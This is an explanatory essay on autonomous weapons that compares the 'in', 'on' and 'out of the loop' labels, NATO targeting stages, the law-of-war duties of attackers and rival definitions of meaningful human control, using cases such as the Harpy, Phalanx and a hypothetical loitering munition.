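# Redefining the "human in the loop" for autonomous weapons through certification standards

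## Autonomous weapons and the legal duties of the people who use them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human action. Identifying means recognising a possible target, selecting means choosing it for attack, and engaging means applying force to it. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists examples including the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles close to a warship, the Patriot air-defence system and the Harpy, an Israeli aircraft that hunts radars. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a report on the subject by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN meeting (2026). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier working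 draft, uses the same three verbs to characterise the weapons.

Governments often promise to keep a human "in the loop" when machines use force, which strictly means that a person approves each engagement. Many weapons in service instead act unless a supervisor stops them ("on the loop") or, once activated, give nobody a way to approve or stop an engagement ("out of the loop"). One proposal is to rely less on the operator and more on certification, a formal finding by an authorised body that a weapon meets a standard for stated conditions of use.

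Suppose that at 10:00 a crew launches a loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, searches it with sensors and explodes on a target. The crew has set the area, a time limit and a list of enemy radar signals. At 10:40 a radar switches on, its signal matches one on the list, and the aircraft dives on the radar. Who decided to attack this radar, if the crew didn't know at launch that it was there and nobody has looked at the spot since?

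The Harpy is the closest real weapon to the one in this example. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, note that observers widely regard it as autonomous, though it remains unclear whether any military has used it in that mode. Manufacturers advertise that most other loitering munitions need an operator's approval for each strike and allow an abort. Deveraux (2026), in a US military monograph, argues that people always control such weapons because they design them, give them missions and determine when and where to use them. That is true of the 10:00 launch, but it would be equally true if the munition had searched for forty days, so it does not settle how much the crew needed to know.

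### The stages of a strike

A strike involves a series of decisions by many people, and the person who releases the weapon may make few of them. Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, follows one routine mission from start to finish. An F-16 pilot has orders to attack a military compound with GPS-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Planners have already described the compound, fixed its coordinates and aim points, estimated the civilian harm and recommended a weapon. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have checked and approved the target.

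The flight follows a cycle that NATO calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In this weather the pilot will typically not see the compound at any point. The pilot flies to the zone from which the bomb can reach the coordinates, a computer indicates when to release it, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot gathers no intelligence about the target and does no legal analysis along the way. Even the damage assessment may be only a report that the bomb hit, which others then have to supplement.

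Set beside the loitering munition, the mission looks like this:

| Stage | F-16 strike on a compound | Loitering munition launched at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of objective | Commanders pick this compound | Commanders pick a class of objects, enemy radars |
| Planning | Staff fix aim points and estimate civilian harm, with software to help | Staff set the area, time limit and radar signals, with software to help |
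| Authorisation | A commander approves the compound | A commander approves the class, area and period |
| Launch | The pilot takes off with the coordinates | The crew launches |
| Identification | Staff, before take-off | Software, at 10:40 |
| Selection | A commander, before take-off | Software, at 10:40 |
| Engagement | The pilot releases the bomb, which guides itself | Software, at 10:40 |
| Damage assessment | The pilot reports and others collect more | Others collect what they can |

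A pilot sent to bomb a compound sees as little of the target as the crew of an autonomous munition that hits a radar, but someone chose the compound and its coordinates before the aircraft took off, whereas no one chose that particular radar. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes this difference central to its definition: after activation, the weapon's sensors match the surroundings against a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, and probably will not know, what will trigger the strike or exactly when and where it will happen.

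Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts the Harpy with HARM, a homing missile that also attacks air-defence sites but is directed by a person and has only a short flight in which to find its target. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that nobody controls a radar-homing missile after launch either, and that the radar could be on top of a school or a hospital. Still, the pilot who fires it has a suspected radar in mind and a reason to think it is a lawful target, and the short flight leaves little time for the situation to change.

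Ekelhof concludes that control in modern targeting belongs to an organisation and that looking for it only at the trigger misses most of it. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues from the same practice that a state may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, provided it follows steps like NATO's and people still make the critical decisions about when and how to employ them. Both are good arguments against focusing only on the moment of firing. They help less with the 10:40 strike, where the earlier stages produced a description of a target and left the munition to apply it.

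### Automation, autonomy and decision support

Engineers and lawyers use "autonomous" differently. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, explains the engineering sense in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). An automated system applies clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, whereas an autonomous system takes in data about an unstructured world, generates options and chooses among them under uncertainty. Most machines fall between the two. The Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, is highly automated and shows a low level of autonomy only when it loses its radio link and lands itself at an emergency airfield.

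By this test, Patriot is mainly automated, as Cummings says, and so is a munition that dives on any signal matching a stored one. The legal sense doesn't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. The ICRC counts as autonomous any weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation, with or without AI, which includes mines. "Autonomous weapon" has this second meaning throughout the legal debate. The engineer's distinction matters again in testing, because testers can check a fixed rule far more completely than software that interprets ambiguous images.

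A Swedish trial in January 2026 was autonomous in both senses. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the trial, reports that the drone detected several objects on a snow-covered test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. People had also defined the mission and started it. A standby pilot kept a continuous link and never intervened.

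The same software would have been a decision-support system if it had sent its ranking to an officer who then decided whether to attack. Decision-support systems propose or rank targets for a person. The ICRC excludes them from its analysis of autonomous weapons, along with weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined.

### Three duties, and who bears them

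International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds states and armed groups. The ICRC observes that these are abstract entities that can comply only through the decisions of people, which is why some rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A munition cannot stand trial as a commander can, or pay compensation as a state can. There is little dispute that responsibility stays with people. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, hold in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the people who launch or program them remain fully responsible. *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for new law, welcomed a line in the UN draft to the effect that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

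Opinions differ on when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation. If it began only at 10:40, no human could make the judgements that the law requires of humans. The crew and its commanders must therefore satisfy themselves at 10:00 about every strike that could occur anywhere in the area while the munition is active, whatever might trigger it, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

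Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances of the time. Military radars and tanks seldom lose that status. A utility truck that soldiers have taken over is a military objective only while they use it, and the ICRC warns that a weapon built to strike such trucks could easily hit similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. Distinction is even harder to apply to people, since a soldier can surrender between launch and strike, and the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target humans. Schmitt and Thurnher argue, however, that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may be lawful where there are no civilians, for instance against tanks in remote desert. The commander's knowledge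 of the area can therefore make up for a crude sensor, as long as that knowledge remains accurate.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Compliance depends on what the attacker reasonably expected at the time. In one of Schmitt and Thurnher's examples, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths, but the strike unpredictably causes fifteen. The attacker has complied with the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive. Both the expected harm and the anticipated advantage can change, however. A strike on a command post that would probably kill five civilians may be justified early in a war, but the same strike gains much less when the enemy is in disarray and near defeat. Expected harm can change even faster, since a road beside the target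 may be empty at 10:00 and full of refugees at 10:40.

Armed forces already estimate civilian harm from a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside, and Schmitt and Thurnher saw no obstacle to programming a weapon to do the same. To compare that harm with the military advantage of an attack, they suggested that a person could set in advance the most civilian harm acceptable for each type of target, such as one civilian for a tank in a high-intensity war. This limit would have to be very conservative, or the crew would have to be able to adjust it as the situation changed. They expected that software would eventually adjust it too, for example by raising the limit for a tank on its way to the front. They argued that the law requires commanders to be reasonable, not perfect, and that machines should be held to no higher standard.

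The judgement behind a limit set in advance can go out of date. Whether a limit that was reasonable at 10:00 still holds at 10:40 depends on how much the war and the neighbourhood could have changed in between. That may be very little on the high seas far from shipping routes, but nearly everything in a city. The ICRC gives this potential for change as its reason for confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians and limiting their area, duration and number of strikes.

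Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take, as far as practically possible, to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing less harmful means, giving warning where circumstances permit, and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that an attacker must cut power lines rather than bomb substations if doing so would disrupt the enemy's command just as effectively and with less risk to civilians. The duty to cancel matters most for the 10:00 launch. In the ICRC's view, instructions issued beforehand are not enough alone, and the law may require a commander to use a different weapon if it would let a person step in before the strike. A crew with a working link could call the munition off at 10:39, but a crew without one could take no further precautions after launch.

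### Standards, certification and weapon reviews

How well a crew can foresee a strike depends partly on what testers have learned about the weapon. Civil aviation offers familiar examples of the terms used in testing and approval. A standard is a written set of requirements for checking a product, a process or a person, such as a rule on what an autopilot must do when a speed sensor fails. Verification is the check that engineers built what the specification describes, for example that the autopilot disconnects and sounds an alarm within the specified time. Validation is the check that the product serves its purpose in real use, for example that tired crews in bad weather hear the alarm and fly on safely. Certification is an authorised body's formal finding that the system meets the standard for stated conditions of use, such as an aviation authority's approval of an airliner for flight in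 icing conditions. A weapon review is a state's examination of whether its forces could lawfully use a new weapon.

People on different sides of the debate have drawn on the analogy with aircraft. The ICRC (2019) pointed out to the UN expert group that civilian standards for autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision, deactivation, predictability and operating limits. In *Borrowing from Airworthiness*, Fugger looks to aviation's safety rules for a way to achieve meaningful human control, the disputed demand that people have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be the ones who really decide on it. According to ARI, certification would show the military and Congress where they can trust a system and in what conditions it will most likely fail. A weapon's approved conditions of use would have to cover targets, places, times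 and circumstances.

A weapon that passes its legal review can still be unlawful to use in some circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of Iraq's SCUD missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate to reliably hit a military target inside a city, so Iraq broke the law when it fired them towards cities, but it could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert.

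## What "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean

The loop in these phrases comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off and measures again. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. A pilot who watches an altimeter and keeps correcting the aircraft's height carries out the same kind of cycle by hand, and so is a human in the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase in M. J. Pedelty's 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems roughly into those with a human in the loop and those without.

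Computers made a third arrangement common. An autopilot can hold the height the pilot chooses, while the pilot watches the instruments and takes over if something goes wrong. Engineers such as Thomas Sheridan called this supervisory control, and it is roughly what people now mean by "on the loop". Armed forces also use "loop" to mean the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a cycle of action described by the fighter pilot John Boyd. DiNapoli notes that many people now treat this loop and the engineers' loop as the same, although engineers were using theirs first.

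Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, defined the three terms in wording that lawyers still quote. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction.

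The philosopher Miller (2025) defines the three terms only by who controls the use of force. An in-the-loop weapon cannot deliver force unless the operator decides that it should. An on-the-loop weapon can deliver force without that decision, but the operator can override it. Nobody can intervene after an out-of-the-loop weapon is activated. These definitions are clearer than the 2012 wording, which does not specify whether a person must command the selection of targets, the use of force or both. Miller calls only out-of-the-loop weapons "autonomous", whereas the usual legal definition also covers weapons with a human supervisor.

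The labels caused confusion almost at once. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) welcomed it as requiring, for the time being, a human in the loop. *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, a post from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), described the same directive as clearance to develop weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. A briefing paper from Human Rights Watch (2013) identified one source of confusion in the directive's term "autonomous weapon system", which covers weapons both with and without a supervisor. According to DiNapoli, the department's policy does not mention the loop at all.

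### Five hard cases

The labels in this table apply to a single engagement, meaning one use of force against one target.

| Case | Label | What a person decides | Last chance to stop a given strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Tomahawk missile fired at a fixed building | In the loop | The building, the aim point and the time of launch | Launch, unless the missile has a working link |
| A Harpy searching for radars | Out of the loop | The area, the list of radar signals and the launch | Launch |
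| A ship's gun in automatic mode | On the loop, if the crew can react in time | When to switch the mode on, and what kinds of object to fire at | Seconds before firing, if at all |
| A single approval for forty strikes in a box on a map | Out of the loop, or on the loop if someone can call off each strike | The kind of target, the box and the time limit | The approval, or later with a working link |
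| A person approving forty machine proposals at five seconds each | In the loop | Yes or no to each proposal | The approval |

The Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, is the easiest to classify. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) explains that cruise missiles fly long distances to targets that a human chain of command has identified, selected and approved. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) adds that a missile flying to preset coordinates cannot select a target. People decide nearly everything about this strike in advance, but without a link to the missile, they can do nothing if a school bus stops outside the building during the flight.

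Saxon writes that the last human decision with the Harpy is to launch it, which is not a judgement about a target. Like the munition launched at 10:00, the Harpy attacks any radar whose signal matches its list, though it breaks off if the radar switches off before impact. People set in advance how close the match must be. Yet the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that there was "always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes". It also said that its current systems had no loitering mode, but its promotional material described a weapon that loiters for hours and operates autonomously. If a company may count the launch as part of target acquisition, it can claim a human in the loop for almost any weapon.

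The Phalanx gun can search for, evaluate, track and engage incoming missiles without help from its crew. A sailor who is ready to switch it off is on the loop. Human Rights Watch, however, treats a weapon as effectively out of the loop when supervision is very limited. Researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, quoted by DiNapoli, say operators of defensive weapons like this may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement but can still shut the weapon down afterwards. In practice, then, the sailor may be on the loop only after the first mistake. The label can also change with a weapon's setting. Crews can run C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, with a human in, on or out of the loop.

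Suppose an officer approves up to forty strikes on armoured vehicles inside a rectangle on a map over the next two hours. The officer has approved the mission but none of the individual engagements, because the approval covers any vehicle that fits the description. If the officer had instead picked out forty particular vehicles from photographs, a human would have been in the loop for all forty engagements, even with a single signature.

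An officer who spends five seconds approving each of forty proposed targets finishes in three minutes and twenty seconds. Because force requires the officer's command, every definition places the officer in the loop, and the software is, strictly speaking, a decision-support system. But the officer may know only what the screen shows about each target.

### Which loop?

DiNapoli illustrates the difficulty with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from obstacles ahead. If the loop is all of driving, the driver is in it, because they steer and decide when to turn the system off. The same driver is on the loop if it includes only the control of speed and distance, which they watch the system do.

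The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft, known as loyal wingmen, to fly with crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, compared the pilot's job to calling plays in American football. Whether that pilot is in the loop when a wingman fires depends on the definition. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. James Baker, a US jurist, holds that a human is always in the loop with AI, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. Under Baker's definition, a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't rule out any weapon.

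Defining the loop as one engagement removes most of this ambiguity. A government's promise that a person will approve each engagement is then definite, whatever its generals also approve for the mission or campaign. Some cases remain unclear, such as whether a swarm attacking a convoy carries out one engagement or thirty. DiNapoli also cites three legal scholars, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who warn that focusing on one decision hides the other places where people shape an automated system. Their warning is a good reason to regulate those places too, but a weaker reason to stop asking who approved the strike.

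### What counts as selecting a target

In everyday speech, to select is to choose among alternatives. Sari shows that in NATO doctrine this choice is narrowed in stages. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, first approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staff checks and a commander's approval follow, as in the F-16 strike on the compound. Finally, the people about to fire confirm that the object in front of them is the one the commander approved. A weapon that "selects" its target therefore finishes a process that people began, and Sari concludes that selection is never fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon.

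How much a weapon does on its own can depend on the user's rules as well as its design. The SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from images. Normally the operator assigns each bomb a target before release. If the bomb can't find that target, the manufacturer leaves it to the customer's policy whether the bomb may attack something else. The manufacturer has also suggested that an upgrade could let the bomb pick a secondary target automatically.

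The UN expert group has struggled with the same word. In 2019 it referred to autonomy in "identification, selection or engagement". A draft of November 2024 used "identify and/or select, and engage", and one of May 2025 dropped "identify" because the chair took "select" to include it. "Identify" returned in December 2025. The draft of June 2026 covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets, but excludes a weapon when the people behind the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". On Sari's reading, forty located vehicles would be such a group, but any armoured vehicle in the box would be a category. A government that wanted to escape the rules would have an interest in presenting a category as a group.

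These choices determine which weapons any new rules would cover. If selecting means only the final approval, a system falls outside the definition when a person clicks yes to whatever the machine proposes. Some delegations worry about this loophole. In 2018 the United Kingdom took a different narrow view, suggesting that Phalanx detects targets by parameters its controller has set but does not also select them by its own reasoning. By that standard very few weapons select anything. Sari would drop "identify", read "select" broadly, and ask which selection tasks people finished before activating each weapon and which they left to the machine. The answers are more informative than a label, and they explain why the Tomahawk and the Harpy differ even when launch is the last human act in both cases.

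Sari rejects the ICRC's view that people must complete the legal assessments by the time they activate the weapon. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object under attack, and people cannot finish verifying an object before it has been found. On this reasoning, anyone who insists that machines may never make any part of a legal assessment must accept that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

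How much this disagreement matters depends on the weapon. A Harpy identifies a radar by the hostile signal that defines the category of target, so Sari accepts that the match requires no separate judgement about what the object is. A weapon that identifies artillery by learned visual features uses features that only tend to accompany artillery, so the machine's share of the assessment is larger and less certain.

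Proportionality raises the same problem, because expected civilian harm depends on the surroundings of the actual target. Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send what it has found to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack. The software can make the assessment, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which requires less advanced technology but severely limits the weapon's usefulness.

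### Approval without understanding

DiNapoli's strongest criticism is that being "in the loop" requires no minimum quality of human involvement. An operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is in the loop, and so is an analyst who has studied the target for a week. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles a human in the loop may play, including correcting errors, slowing the process, taking the blame and, as a "warm body", simply keeping a job. DiNapoli quotes a former C-RAM operator as saying that the operator "just presses the button" to authorise the weapon, in a time close to the limits of human reaction. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, wrote in a passage cited by Human Rights Watch that oversight by a "rubber stamp" would not be effective.

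Whether such an approval counts depends on its purpose. It may be enough to identify someone to hold responsible, though whether blaming that person is fair is a separate question. To catch a wrong target, the person needs evidence beyond the machine's proposal. In Miller's example, software searches a large forest and proposes a camouflaged vehicle as a target. An analyst then examines further close-up images to verify that the people in it are enemy combatants, and an operator locks the weapon on only after a commander accepts the analyst's judgement. Five seconds seems too short for the analyst's work, though experiments would have to establish how many errors people catch at that pace.

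### The case against the loop

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Defense Department should stop using the loop to evaluate AI. DiNapoli argues that the loop's boundaries are vague and that human approval can become a rubber stamp. The phrase also leaves out some of the people involved and puts the machine at the centre, in DiNapoli's view.

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Steering control had passed inadvertently from one bridge station to another, and the crew became confused. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. ProPublica reported that nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system had faced any known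 consequences. DiNapoli argues that investigators looked first at the sailors because they were in the loop, although designers and buyers had made some of the decisive choices years earlier.

DiNapoli also objects that the loop terms describe people by their position relative to a machine, when war is a human activity and the machine should be a tool. DiNapoli proposes replacing them with meaningful human control, defined as a person's ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can exercise this control by designing and testing a system, operating it, or supervising it, and less involvement in one requires more in another. On this account, even C-RAM in fully automatic mode can be under human control, because engineers have written their judgement into its software and tested it.

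This replacement keeps more of the loop distinction than the article's title suggests. DiNapoli acknowledges that operating a system corresponds roughly to "in the loop" and supervising it to "on the loop". The argument shows that the old labels cover two kinds of control and omit a third, design and testing. Its most disputable claim is that more of one kind can make up for less of another. A ministry could cite a long test programme to justify removing the operator, and the ICRC has questioned whether control during development and deployment can compensate for little or none when the weapon attacks.

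### The case for keeping the labels

The labels are short enough for a soldier or a minister to remember, and an inspector can check them. For each mode of operation, the inspector can use trials and data logs to find out whether the weapon fires if nobody approves, whether the abort command stops it, and how late the operator can send that command. It is much harder to check whether an operator understood a target.

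Miller thinks the labels also mark a moral distinction. Miller argues that only people can recognise moral reasons and act on them, while a machine can follow only physical stand-ins for those reasons, such as a rule to shoot at armed figures in light blue uniforms with nobody else close by. Necessity and proportionality depend on what is at stake in a battle, and their content changes from one war to the next, so Miller doubts that any set of stand-ins will match them and concludes that morally responsible people must keep control. Miller would prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons and prefer in-the-loop weapons wherever they can do the job, but would allow on-the-loop weapons in some combat conditions where in-the-loop weapons can't.

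The easiest of these to accept is one in which the people in charge always have enough time and information to decide whether to override the weapon. Another is a mass attack, for example by many enemy fighter aircraft, in an area known to contain no civilians. People can't judge each attacker in time, and Miller doesn't require them to, but someone must be able to prevent the weapon from starting and to stop it at any point during the fight.

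Miller describes the last situation as a dilemma. A single apparent attacker approaches too fast for anyone to make an informed judgement, and destroying it will probably harm civilians nearby. The machine has probably misidentified it, but if the identification is correct, letting the attacker through will kill civilians on a massive scale. Miller holds that using the weapon could be justified, depending on the stakes.

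In that situation the operator has a switch but no basis for deciding whether to use it. Human Rights Watch would call the weapon effectively out of the loop. If the stakes justify using this weapon, they would seem to justify using an identical one without the switch, which Miller would ban. The line between "on" and "out" is much easier to defend in the mass attack, because the weapon keeps firing and a crew that sees it shoot down a friendly aircraft can stop it from shooting down another. One obvious reason to build a weapon without an override is that an enemy may be able to jam the radio link, though Miller finds it hard to see why anyone would leave the override out if they could include it.

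The labels describe when a person can intervene relative to the choice of a particular target. A person in the loop must approve the target after someone or something has picked it. A person on the loop can intervene at that stage but need not. A person out of the loop acts for the last time before the target is picked. The labels don't specify how much the person knows, how long they have to think or how many strikes one decision covers. For example, a crew that studies an empty stretch of sea for a day and then launches a Harpy to search it for ten minutes is out of the loop. That crew may still have decided more about what the weapon hits than an officer who approves forty targets in three minutes and twenty seconds.

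## What would make human control meaningful

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for what the loop labels leave out. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. The group's 2013 paper on UK policy set three requirements, which the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* reproduces. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing any specific object as a target. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

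Article 36 wanted to exclude both a machine that applies force without any human control and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, with no real awareness of what is happening. Roff and Moyes (2016) set out these exclusions as premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate the second case with an operator who fires whenever a light bulb comes on. DiNapoli later used the same example against the "human in the loop".

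The word "meaningful" was a placeholder. Article 36 accepted "appropriate", "significant" or "necessary" as equivalents, and Roff and Moyes explain that the word mainly indicates that governments still have to work out a definition together. Several writers have since proposed definitions, which are easiest to compare by applying them to the same weapon.

Suppose a crew launches a drone that carries one anti-tank charge. It searches ten square kilometres of farmland for up to thirty minutes and dives on the first object that its image software classifies as an enemy tank. Photographs taken just before launch show no civilians. The enemy is jamming radio signals, so the crew cannot view the drone's camera feed or call it off. The search area is a square just over three kilometres on each side, and a car on the road through it can cross in about three minutes, so the photographs can be out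 of date long before the drone finds anything.

### Conditions drawn from weapons in service

Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, looked to current practice for the conditions that make human control meaningful. They argued that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide. Soldiers entering a room may have fractions of a second. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot down missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision, without a person approving each shot.

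They found three things in all these cases. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. These people have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that they act lawfully. Designers, testers and trainers have done enough work beforehand to give the operators effective control. No single person needs to know everything, since a pilot may rely on the planners who chose the target, but each person is responsible for their own part.

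The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had given the UN a stricter list of requirements in May 2014. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate about the target and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody can call back a thrown rock, and that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

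The drone can pass their test. The crew decides to launch it, understands how it works and has photographs of the area, though whether the photographs are enough depends on what the law requires for a half-hour search. The precedents support this verdict less than they seem to, because the drone chooses its own target and can't be recalled, and none of their examples has both properties. A rock can't be recalled in flight, but the thrower chose the target, and a ship's defensive gun chooses its own targets while a crew stands by to switch it off. What armed forces have accepted so far is therefore weak evidence of how much control a new kind of weapon needs. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) presented the three components as a description of control over existing weapons and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

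### Control over each attack

Roff and Moyes asked what gives a user control over technology in general, and arrived at four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, and it breaks down without causing a catastrophe.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place of use.
- A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
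- Particular people are accountable to a certain standard, and they know this in advance.

Roff and Moyes allow either a person or another system or process to intervene, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A drone without a radio link might therefore qualify if separate software broke off the dive whenever it detected people near the tank.

Roff and Moyes's more distinctive demand is that people exercise control over each individual attack. The people who plan or decide on an attack have a duty of precaution, and Roff and Moyes infer from this that someone must make a new legal judgement for each attack, at the tactical level. Under their standard, a general's order for the whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new order. They fear that autonomy will lead people to use the word "attack" too broadly. If a week of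 hunting for tanks across a province counted as a single attack, one legal judgement would cover all of it, and the commander who made it could predict almost nothing about the strikes.

The drone makes one attack if it carries one charge, but with six it could destroy six tanks in different corners of the square over half an hour. Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can include several targets, but they give no figure for how close together the strikes must be in space and time. Whether the same search is under human control could therefore depend on how many charges the drone carries.

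### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for a whole system of people, machines and procedures.

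The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change. A drone fails to track the commander's reasons if it attacks a tank when the commander would have held fire because the crew were surrendering or a family was sheltering behind it. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, quotes the two philosophers as asking for commanders with "a sound understanding of the function, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon.

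Neither condition is defined by control hardware such as a button or a radio link. A drone without a supervisor could satisfy tracking if it held fire whenever the commander would, and a drone under full manual control could fail it if the operator panicked. This is an advantage over definitions based on hardware, but it makes tracking hard to check. Testers could stage the same scene with and without a family beside the tank and see whether the drone behaves differently. If it does, it may still be reacting to something irrelevant. Kwik retells a story about a neural network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned whether the sky was overcast. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, tells it about a network that had to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The versions differ enough that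 the story is better as a warning than as evidence. The danger is still real, because a drone that had learned to recognize the weather instead of its targets could pass every trial in which the weather happened to match the correct answer.

### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

Other writers doubt that any single formula can cover every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, a 2019 article, called the requirement "little more than an empty box" and began to fill it with five levels of control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

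- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** software selects a target and a person must approve it.
- **L4:** software selects and engages targets, and a supervisor can override it.
- **L5:** software selects and engages targets within a mission that people defined at activation, and nobody takes any further part.

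Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the level of human control a weapon needs depends on three roles that a person must always be able to fill. The person must prevent the weapon's failures from unlawfully harming civilians, be someone a court could hold criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. They would require L1 or L2 by default. States could agree on exceptions, each written as an "if-then" rule about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, L4 would be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming shells in a sufficiently orderly setting.

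The drone fails this test. Its ability to loiter and its learned image recognition both count in favour of L1 or L2. A tank also has people inside, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would require L3 for such targets even in a desert without civilians, so that someone can check whether the crew has surrendered. They exclude L5 unless the area and time are so limited that the operator is really choosing the target. A salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks counts as L1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. A Brimstone, a British missile that can search a "kill box" drawn by its operator, does not qualify, although the operator must already believe the box contains targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the Royal Air Force had to add a laser-guided mode to Brimstone because the original, purely autonomous version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.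 Those rules show how cautious one air force was in one campaign, and a war between armoured armies might produce looser ones.

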